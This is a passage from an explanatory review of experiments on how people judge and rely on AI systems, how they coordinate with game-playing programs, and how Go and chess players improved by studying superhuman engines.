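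The researchers also conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, 83 per cent of participants who disagreed with the model on the first question were persuaded, before it had any record. After a perfect record the figure was 90 per cent, not a significant rise. But the model was defending the right answer in most of the first discussions and only half of the last ones, which inflates the starting figure. In an unplanned comparison that allowed for this, a perfect record raised persuasion from 74 to 90 per cent. It is fairly safe to say that people start out willing to follow a language model, but less certain that a good record makes them much more willing.

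### Judging a machine without outcomes

If people never learn the right answers, they have to judge the machine by something else. In three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on the cases where they felt confident.

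This rule of thumb works if a person's confidence is justified. Suppose the analyst is right about 95 per cent of the aircraft she feels sure of, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She will agree on 86 per cent of those images with software that is right 90 per cent of the time, and on 68 per cent with software that is right 70 per cent of the time. After a few dozen images she has a fair chance of telling whether her software is the good one or the poor one. But if she is right about only 55 per cent of the images she feels sure of, as Jones and colleagues' participants were on their most confident answers, she will agree with the good software 54 per cent of the time and the poor software 52 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from agreement. The rule can also mislead an expert who is nearly always right when she is sure. Agreement on the images that are easy for her does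 not show how well the software does on the hard ones, unless human projection is justified and the same images are easy for both.

Lu and Yin's result affects how the experiments without feedback apply to other settings. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. The perfect adviser and the one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant twice, and anyone who judged them by agreement would have found them equally good. In work where people's confident judgements are usually correct, a machine that was always wrong would contradict most of those judgements, and people would probably notice. The experiments show how people do without that clue, which may also be missing for beginners or for anyone who consults a machine on a subject they know little about.

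Even so, participants had another clue to the adviser's reliability, because its false arguments were less convincing. In the third experiment, on the first four questions and without feedback, the language model persuaded people who disagreed with it 81 per cent of the time when it defended a right answer and 48 per cent when it defended a wrong one. But those who had just heard four false arguments were no more sceptical on the fifth question than those who had heard none. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Bare hints gave people no such clue, since participants followed right and wrong ones about equally often.

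The evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong arguments is mixed. People who had the right answer were harder to mislead when they were more confident. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the language model misled them 82 per cent of the time when they were 50 per cent confident and 60 per cent of the time when they were 90 per cent confident. But people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not resist wrong arguments any better, even though they had answered more of the questions correctly. Only 3 per cent called themselves advanced, so this is weak evidence about real specialists. People who reported in a questionnaire that they liked effortful thinking were more resistant.

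Explanations have so far not been a good substitute for outcomes, though they are the usual suggestion for helping people judge a machine when outcomes are scarce. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that explanations can improve people's understanding of AI advice, but that most existing methods have not helped users assess how far to trust the system. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which showing people outcomes mattered more for their trust than making the system interpretable.

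### Reports that do not change

People do not always use the feedback they are given. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on ten grammar problems, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. After each one, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. About two-thirds of these ratings were the same as the participant's previous one.

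On average, people's reports moved about half as far as a benchmark that combines prior belief and evidence correctly. This average is misleading because it largely reflects a mix of many reports that didn't change and a smaller number that moved by roughly the right amount. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the reports that changed, these moved about 95 per cent as far as the benchmark. The researchers warn against concluding that people are nearly ideal learners when they do update, because selecting only the reports that moved is bound to make the adjustments look larger.

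The further an outcome was from what people expected, the more often they changed their next report, which fits the error-driven rule of Li and Steyvers. It also means that people who already expect the machine to be right will usually see nothing that prompts them to reconsider.

Some people never changed their report within a task. Biswas and colleagues compared several possible descriptions of each person's ten reports on a task, and "no change at all" fitted best in 36 per cent of the sequences they could classify. That figure is rough, because when they simulated people who never updated, their method identified the pattern only 60 per cent of the time.

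Participants who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy over the 30 problems were off by about 30 percentage points from start to finish. The other participants reduced their error from about 31 points to 21. Both groups had received equally surprising feedback, so the first group did not simply have less to learn from. The researchers did not find that AI literacy, confidence or skill at the task predicted who would keep the same estimate.

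People can also report the same estimate when their belief has changed slightly. Strickland and colleagues cite research suggesting that sudden jumps in estimates may also come from an experiment's design, when leaving an answer alone takes less effort than changing it. In the vessel experiments, the slider started at 50 every time, so students had to enter an estimate for each vessel even if they had not changed their minds. Biswas and colleagues propose testing other ways of presenting the evidence, such as a running summary of the machine's successes and failures. An analyst who dismisses each error as a one-off might respond differently to a display showing that the software has been wrong on seven of the last 20 low-confidence images.

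### Rare errors, real stakes

All of these experiments showed people many more errors than a good system would make. A participant in the dot experiment saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. Students who started with the 90 per cent accurate vessel software, which was among the better machines in these studies, still saw four errors in their first 40 cases.

Giving recent cases heavy weight also works less well when errors are rare. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, a run of ten cases contains no errors about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who goes by the last ten cases will usually think the software is perfect and, just after an error, think it is wrong at least one time in ten. The rule of three shows that no short run can establish an error rate as low as one in 100.

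A long clean record may also make her slower to adjust to a real change. In the worked example above, three wrong answers in a row at 90 per cent confidence would bring the accuracy she expects from the machine below one-half. If she had first seen 100 right answers at that confidence, her expectation under the same rule would have climbed to about 99 per cent, and it would take six wrong answers in a row to bring it below one-half. This calculation extends the model well beyond the 50 trials on which Li and Steyvers tested it, and real people might react more sharply. But three extra mistakes would matter if an opponent had found a way to disguise his aircraft.

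The sessions were also short. Participants in the dot experiment learned in one sitting, and Li and Steyvers note that nobody knows how much they would retain the next day or carry over to another system. Jones and colleagues had people take part in five discussions in one session, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at work may have hundreds over a year.

It is harder to say which way the low stakes skewed the results. Li and Steyvers paid a bonus of one cent for each correct answer, up to 50 cents, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy. People might check a machine more carefully if a mistake could kill somebody, but they might also be busier, more tired or less willing to overrule a system their organization had told them to use. None of these experiments tested professionals at their own work. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and the West Point cadets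 in the aircraft experiment were still in training.

Professionals can often work out the answer for themselves, an advantage that the dot experiment deliberately removed. How much this helps depends on whether they can recognize the cases where the software is likely to be wrong, which may not be the cases that look difficult to a person.

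## Experiments on the mismatch between human and machine reasoning

People can misjudge a machine because the cases it gets wrong may not be the ones people find hard. A blurred photograph may be difficult for the analyst but not for her aircraft software, which may instead fail on a sharp picture of a common aircraft in unusual paint. People can also misjudge a machine because it relies on different features of a case. The software may have learned to label aircraft partly by the sky behind them, and the chess program AlphaZero has priorities that strong players find unfamiliar. When people act together with a machine, they may also misread its actions. If the software displays no label because it failed to process the image, the analyst may assume that the aircraft is harmless.

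### Which cases are hard

Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model it in two parts. A person thinks of the machine as having a single level of ability, like a pupil taking a test, and she estimates how hard each task is for it with this formula:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

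If λ is 0, she sees the machine's difficulties as they are. If λ is 1, she assumes they are the same as people's.

Projection also changes what a person learns from a single answer. Suppose a strong pupil solves 99 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 90 and 20 per cent. The weak pupil is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. A teacher who initially thinks a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak should put the chance that the pupil is strong at 9 per cent after a mistake on an easy problem, and 33 per cent after a mistake on a hard one. This reasoning is sound for pupils, but if both problems are equally hard for a machine, the two mistakes should count the same.

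To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT solved 82 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including those that nearly everyone solved. How hard people found a problem was therefore almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

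The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on individual problems. The predictions fell from about 90 per cent on the easiest problems to about 65 per cent on the hardest. Their average, 80 per cent, was close to ChatGPT's overall accuracy, but people misjudged which problems it would get wrong, which they would need to know for calibrated reliance. Someone acting on these beliefs would trust ChatGPT too much on easy problems, which she could probably solve herself, and too little on hard ones, where she needed help.

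About 800 participants also saw one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem and then revised a prediction. A right answer raised their expectations more if people found the problem hard. The researchers estimated a difference of about 13 percentage points between a very hard problem and a very easy one. A wrong answer lowered expectations more if the problem was easy, but this effect was smaller, about five points.

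ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old system, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not claim that its flat results describe AI in general. The lasting finding is that people used human difficulty to predict how well the system would do, even though human difficulty did not predict its performance. People also seem to project their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants projected their own choices onto generative AI about as strongly as onto other people, but they predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

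### Whether experience corrects the belief

People might drop a wrong assumption after enough experience. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants gave each of 30 easy and 30 hard problems to either a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether the problem had been solved. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

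In the researchers' model, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI never settles on this division of labour. If the AI beats people on hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability and must therefore beat them on easy problems too. She ends up using it for everything or for nothing. If she uses it for nothing, she sees no results that could change her mind.

The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box", described in impersonal terms. After the 60 decisions, 34 per cent of the 59 people with Morgan chose the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent of the 58 with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55 per cent made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent in the black box group.

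In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also reduced the share who chose the AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants misjudged which problems people found easy, so they told the second sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level.

The difference between 78 and 66 per cent is also hard to detect from so few problems. A participant who gave half of the easy problems to each side would see 15 results for people and 15 for the AI. In those results, the AI would do at least as well as people about 30 per cent of the time by luck alone. Some of those who chose the AI for everything may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading sample. But such luck is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups. The black-box description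 lowered participants' expectations of the AI from the start, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people still expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated after seeing evidence to the contrary. Prior expectations also persisted in the dot experiment, where many participants never learned to use a reversed confidence signal.

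### Which features of a case count

A machine can also differ from people in what it treats as similar. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, compares each question with a stock of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject. Its measure of similarity is related to human judgements but not identical to them.

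Dreyfuss and Raux used real conversations with Dewey to test how people react to such failures. For example, a user might ask which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. They found five such pairs, which other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

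They then recruited 905 parents and expectant parents online. Everyone saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which were reasonable misunderstandings for 451 participants and unreasonable for the other 454. Unreasonable failures reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75 per cent more. Offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 49 per cent of the "reasonable" group chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of the "unreasonable" group. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the "reasonable" group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the "unreasonable" group (about 6) used it. With so few users, the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in beliefs.

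The experiment shows that people infer more from a strange mistake than from an understandable one. Whether they should depends on the machine. A person who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably confused in general. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the same mistake implies little about Dewey, because Dewey always displays the closest match by its own measure and most of its answers are useful. But they did not test whether strange mistakes come more often from worse chatbots. If they do, some extra suspicion would be justified.

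### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a general-purpose machine on every question, so people have to generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these generalizations. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

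For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, they followed human ideas about which subjects belong together. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry will probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom will not affect their expectations about arithmetic. It also predicts that people revise 46 per cent of the time after wrong answers and 32 per cent of the time after right ones.

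These inferences can be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, and people who saw this became more confident that it would solve other problems. It then failed an almost identically worded problem about the same team. It also solved an economics problem but got a sum wrong.

A more capable machine can be worse to use if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who realizes that the first model can do only arithmetic uses it for nothing else and gets no wrong answers. She assumes that the second can do all mathematics, and if she asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong. She also gets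 twice as many right answers as from the first model, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models by comparing the models' answers with estimates of what people expected. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user would rely on any answer she thought more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst when she required 99 per cent confidence because mistakes would be very harmful. The second result is fragile because the scores were close, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392 on a scale from zero to one. The calculation also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the expectations were a statistical model's estimates rather than decisions by people with something at stake. The result supports the idea that impressive answers can make people overconfident, but it does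 not establish that better models are generally more dangerous to rely on.

### How to read a partner's actions

Prediction is enough when a person only has to accept or reject an answer. When she acts jointly with a partner, she also has to understand what the partner is trying to do, and the partner has to understand her. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves. A program trained this way can prepare for a perfect opponent in a competitive game, where a human opponent's mistakes only help it. But in a cooperative game, a program that is trained for a perfect partner may choose a plan that fails as soon as the partner does something else.

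*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether programs work better with people after training with a model of human players. The experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three kinds of program. Two kinds had trained only with other programs, and the third had trained with a simple imitation of human players built from recorded games. Teams with the third kind scored significantly higher overall, doing better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

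In a ring-shaped kitchen, the programs trained without human data usually played as if everyone would move in one particular direction. People had no preferred direction, so the two collided until the person gave way. People also learned the programs' habits during play, a form of coordination learning in which only the people adjusted. One program always carried soup by the same route, even when somebody was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such learning explains why the third program's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulations, where the imitation human could not adapt.

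Interpretation is harder in the card game Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five piles in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Each hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. There are too few hints to describe every card, so a good player considers why her partner gave that hint at that moment. Programs that train together can develop private codes. One pair learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

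Such codes work only with a partner who knows them. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists a program that averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself but 3.0 with unfamiliar programs. Researchers designed another program, Other-Play, to avoid private codes. It averaged 22.5 with unfamiliar programs, but only 15.8 with people in a small earlier experiment. These figures come from studies with different conditions, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

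Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program that follows human-written rules. Participants did not know which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

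The players' preferences were a poor guide to their scores. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, the best score anyone achieved with it. All three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although one of them had scored 70 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second. Because participants changed partners between the sets, they must have improved by getting used to the game or its interface rather than to a particular program. Improvement within a set would be better evidence that people were learning their partner's habits, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

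Researchers have since tested more people and studied what makes a program a good partner. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu and colleagues tested Hanabi programs with 241 people. Some properties of the program, such as how varied its actions were and how well it worked with other programs, predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment in which 94 people played two games each with another person, a rule-based program and a learned one. The games with another person provide a comparison missing from the 2021 experiment, which could not show how much of their frustration with Other-Play people would also have felt with a human stranger.

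Experts may need such a comparison most, because they have their own conventions. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi programs tended to work better with less experienced players, while experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, scored best with other experts. There were too few games to be sure of this pattern, but it fits the complaints of the experienced players in 2021, who may have lost more than novices when a partner ignored the usual meaning of a hint.

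*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used chess to test whether a strong program can be made easier to work with. In the cooperative variants it studied, a strong engine and a weaker one play on the same side. Conventional engines were poor partners because they chose moves without considering who else would be playing. Engines designed for weaker partners did better in these variants than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, although they were worse at ordinary chess. The result shows that strength and compatibility are different properties, but it does not show that people would benefit, because the weaker partners were also engines.

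### Why difference can also help

These mismatches can help as well as harm, so making machines reason like people would not be a complete solution. A machine that made all the same mistakes as its user could not correct any of them. Consider two judges who each choose correctly between two options 80 per cent of the time. If their errors coincide, both are wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the second opinion adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2), so at least one is right in the other 96 per cent.

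To benefit, somebody has to tell which judge is right. With independent errors, both judges are right in 64 per cent of cases and they disagree in 32 per cent. If q is the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly, then

team accuracy = 64% + q × 32%

Settling disagreements by coin toss gives q = 0.5 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, no better than either judge alone. Settling three-quarters of them correctly gives 88 per cent, and settling all of them correctly gives the maximum, 96 per cent.

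When one judge is better than the other, the standard is higher than chance, because the person could always side with the better judge. The aircraft analyst settled 19 of her 26 disagreements with the software correctly, which is much better than chance, but she would have settled 20 correctly by always accepting its answer.

Dividing the work in advance can be easier than choosing between answers. In the delegation experiment, with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, people alone would solve about half and the AI alone 66 per cent. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would raise the share solved to 72 per cent. Participants needed to know only which kind of problem each side did better. The team would reach 83 per cent if both sides answered every problem, their errors were independent and someone could always pick the right answer, which nobody can do.

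Human projection makes both methods harder to use. People do not see how their strengths differ from the machine's, so they divide the work badly or not at all. When their answers conflict with the machine's, they trust it on cases that look easy and distrust it on cases that look hard, even if it is equally reliable on both.

The argument for difference applies more to errors of judgement than to signals between partners. A machine that reasons differently can detect what an analyst misses, but a hint in Hanabi works only if both players interpret it the same way. It may therefore be worth making a machine's signals more human without changing its judgements in the same way. The chess results suggest that this separation has limits, because the better partner in joint play gave up some of its own strength.

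### Whether explanations help people choose

Designers often hope explanations will solve the problem by showing people when the machine is right. In the two-judges example, an explanation is useful only if it raises q. If the judges are equally good and the explanation makes a person accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, q stays the same.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's reasons did help people distinguish good advice from bad, since right arguments persuaded them 81 per cent of the time and wrong ones 48 per cent. If the two equally good judges were a person and a machine, and the person responded to the machine's arguments at these rates, she would settle about two-thirds of their disagreements correctly and the team's accuracy would rise from 80 to about 85 per cent.

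But reasons also made wrong advice more persuasive than a bare hint, even to participants who had the right answer and felt very sure of it. Whether reasons help overall depends on whether the person or the machine is usually right when they disagree. Reasons help most when the person is often wrong and can follow the argument, and do the most harm to people who are usually right but easily persuaded.

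An analyst with ten seconds per image has no time for such a discussion, and according to *To Err Is AI!*, most existing explanation methods have not brought a similar benefit. The researchers had also told the adviser which answer to defend, so its arguments show that an explanation can be convincing without describing how the machine reached its answer.

Explanations could even strengthen human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux count the ability to explain among the traits that make a machine seem human, and people were more likely to use the AI for everything when it seemed human, but the effect of explanations was not tested separately. Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest, without having tested it, telling users directly about the pattern of a machine's performance, for instance that it fails easy problems as often as hard ones.

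An explanation is more likely to improve the analyst's choices if it shows her something she can check at a glance. If the software marks the part of the image that decided its answer, and the mark is on a patch of cloud, she has a reason to overrule it. If the mark is on the tail, she still has to know what a hostile aircraft's tail looks like. A trial of such a display would have to count how often people accept right and wrong advice separately, because either could raise overall acceptance.

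## Game records: what players gained from superhuman machines

The experiments on judging and working with machines mostly left open whether people get better at a task themselves by studying a machine that does it better than any person. Professional Go records can help answer this because players are not allowed to use a program during a match, so their games show how well they play unaided.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Leela, a program stronger than the best professionals, became publicly available in February 2017, and professionals began to study with it and with successors such as Leela Zero and KataGo.

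These programs gave players much better outcome feedback. Before, players learned the result only after a couple of hundred moves, then argued with colleagues about which move had lost the game. A program estimates the chance of winning after every move. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in an interview that a move is an error if it lowers that chance from 60 to 40 per cent, and that the old discussions had become almost meaningless.

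### Sixty-six flat years, then a rise

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The grade is

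move quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 52 per cent of the time and the player's 49 per cent, the grade is 97.

Engine grades are needed to detect a general improvement in play, because if everybody gets better at the same rate, players still win half their games on average. After adjusting for which players were active each year, Shin and colleagues found that move quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

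Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers looked in each game for the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. This move should come later as the records grow, and for decades it did, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

Before superhuman programs, professionals' novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which cut the difference to 0.09, though novel moves were still no better than other moves on average. Because only one of the first 60 moves in each game was novel, novel moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the total improvement. They could have contributed more indirectly, if players who dropped old habits also played the following moves better. Shin and colleagues leave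 open whether this happened.

### Who improved, and at what stage of the game

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, studied a shorter period in more detail. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's best move. Afterwards this loss fell by 0.76 points, or about 30 per cent. Over a player's first 15 moves, the improvement adds up to about 11 points against an opponent who has not improved.

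Players made about a third fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and they more often chose the move the program rated highest. Move quality did not improve after the 2015 release of a new version of Crazy Stone, a program that played well below professional level. This suggests that professionals needed a program that was better than they were, rather than just one that was always available for practice.

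Nobody recorded how much each player studied with a program, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used programs to different extents. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Players from China and South Korea improved more than players from Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted far less attention. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the strongest: they closed up to 49 per cent of their gap to the program, while the top tenth closed 45 per cent.

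The gains were largest in the opening. The younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but 0.050 over the first 180. If both averages cover the same games, it was about 0.02 points per move on moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the opening figure.

### Memorised lines or understanding

Memorisation would produce a gain concentrated in the opening. Every game starts from an empty board, so a player can prepare opening moves at home and expect to use them. By the middle of a game, players almost always face a position that nobody has seen before.

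*The dual edges of AI* (2025), by the same four researchers, reports direct evidence of copying in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The researchers examined the standard sequences that players use to divide up a corner, and defined each by its first eight moves. The four most popular sequences had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years. After the release of Leela, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37 per cent. One sequence that players had almost never used before reached 18.7 per cent.

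This convergence is compatible with the increase in novelty. If professionals all replace their old patterns with the same few new ones, their games become more alike while also departing further from past games. They also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, so some of the improvement in later moves could come from extra thinking time rather than new insight.

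Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorisation could explain all of these changes. About 60 per cent of the moves in their data differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of games had become unique by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, as though people could have seen them before 2016.

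These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but a player can memorise more than the moves one program recommends. A professional who learned a move from Leela Zero in 2018 would count as thinking for himself if KataGo recommended a different one. Players can also prepare replies for when an opponent is likely to depart from the recommended moves. The 600,000 added moves cover only about 10,000 games, which is probably a small sample of what professionals have looked at on their screens.

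Players can also learn something between a memorized sequence and an understanding of why it works. A player might learn from a program that invading a corner early is better than her teachers believed. She could use this in positions she has never seen, but she might not be able to explain it or say when it stops being true. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that an engine's evaluation identifies the move it rates highest but not the ideas behind the choice, so it gives her little help with the explanation. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. Her judgement is consistent with a gain that shrinks as positions become less familiar, but game records test understanding less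 directly than the experiments that taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero.

Modern professionals seem willing to play more complicated positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly parts of the board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. Positions with strong dependencies, where one move can affect several fights at once, have been more common in professional games since 2016 than in the years before.

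But players have not learned to handle these positions as programs do. When the game is still close, players' error rate rises steadily through the late middlegame, while the programs' rate stays low. Beginners' games have more entanglement than masters' games, so more entanglement is not in itself a sign of skill. Professionals may have adopted a style from the programs without acquiring all the calculating ability that makes it work.

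### What before-and-after records leave open

All professionals could use Leela from the day of its release, so there is no comparison group of similar players without it. Some changes in play also began before the superhuman programs. Cerioli and colleagues found that the entanglement of professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. They note that the first programs like Crazy Stone appeared at about that time, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the rise, and Choi and colleagues found no gain in move quality from the 2015 version. Older influences are also possible. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, uses four centuries of games to study how openings reflect the ways players obtain and share information.

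The sudden rise after 2016 is still hard to explain without the programs. A slow change in training or in the sharing of games would not produce a sharp rise after 66 fairly flat years, or a larger effect in the countries that paid more attention to AlphaGo. The size of the improvement is less certain.

One reason to be cautious about the measured improvement is that the programs grading the moves are the same ones, or the same kind, that players study. A professional who copies Leela Zero's top-rated move gets a perfect grade from Leela Zero even if another move is just as good. If the program wrongly rates a new opening one point higher than an old one, every player who switches will appear to have improved. The programs beat the best professionals, so their evaluations must be better on the whole, but an average gain of 0.76 points is small enough for a shared bias to matter. Grading the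 moves with KataGo instead of Leela Zero helps only partly, because programs that learned in similar ways may favour the same moves.

Results between groups of players avoid this problem, since no program decides who wins. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points, and could attribute only about a fifth of that to better opening moves. Part of the rest may be due to age. The researchers assigned players to the two groups by their age in February 2017, and a teenager in 2015 would probably have gained on a 40-year-old without any program.

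Matches between people and programs offer another check. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a match in which Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, an advantage roughly equal to one extra move. He lost the first game and won the next two. This shows that the best player is not hopelessly far behind in actual play. It doesn't show that he had become stronger, because he hadn't played the same match before he began studying with programs.

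Early chess computers allow a better comparison because they did not reach everyone at once. Western European players could buy them from 1977, while Soviet players had to wait until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. It found that access to the computers improved the play of people who were weaker than the computers and had few human partners. But the computers did not make the mistakes people make, and players who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes, a skill that wins games against people.

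### Chess players who choose their own feedback

Professionals study for a living, so they will probably use any tool that helps, but most people can decide each time whether to look at the feedback. On the free chess website Lichess, a player can have Stockfish, a superhuman program, analyze a finished game and show the mistakes and the better moves. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,251 people through up to 50 games each against computer opponents.

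People asked for this feedback after 21 per cent of their wins but only 11 per cent of their losses, although players can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. Accuracy averaged 88 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each loss a player had analysed was associated with accuracy about 0.05 points higher, and each analysed win with accuracy about 0.05 points lower.

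Even this small gain may come from motivation rather than feedback, because a player determined to improve will analyse her losses but also solve puzzles and read books. To separate the two effects, Riedl and Bogert used factors that they thought had little to do with a player's determination, such as whether she had already discovered the feedback feature and how many games other people analysed on the same day. With this correction, the average effect of the feedback was zero.

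The correction is open to doubt, because determined players probably also discover the feature sooner. The study mostly covers casual players over a few weeks, and it could not measure how carefully anyone read the feedback. It is therefore good evidence that offering everyone feedback does little on average, but weaker evidence that studying the feedback carefully would do little.

Riedl and Bogert also conclude that the feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. These figures do not correct for motivation, so they don't show how much of the gain the feedback caused. The difference is also tiny. At this rate, 50 analysed games would widen the gap by 0.8 points, and the average player analysed 1.2 games.

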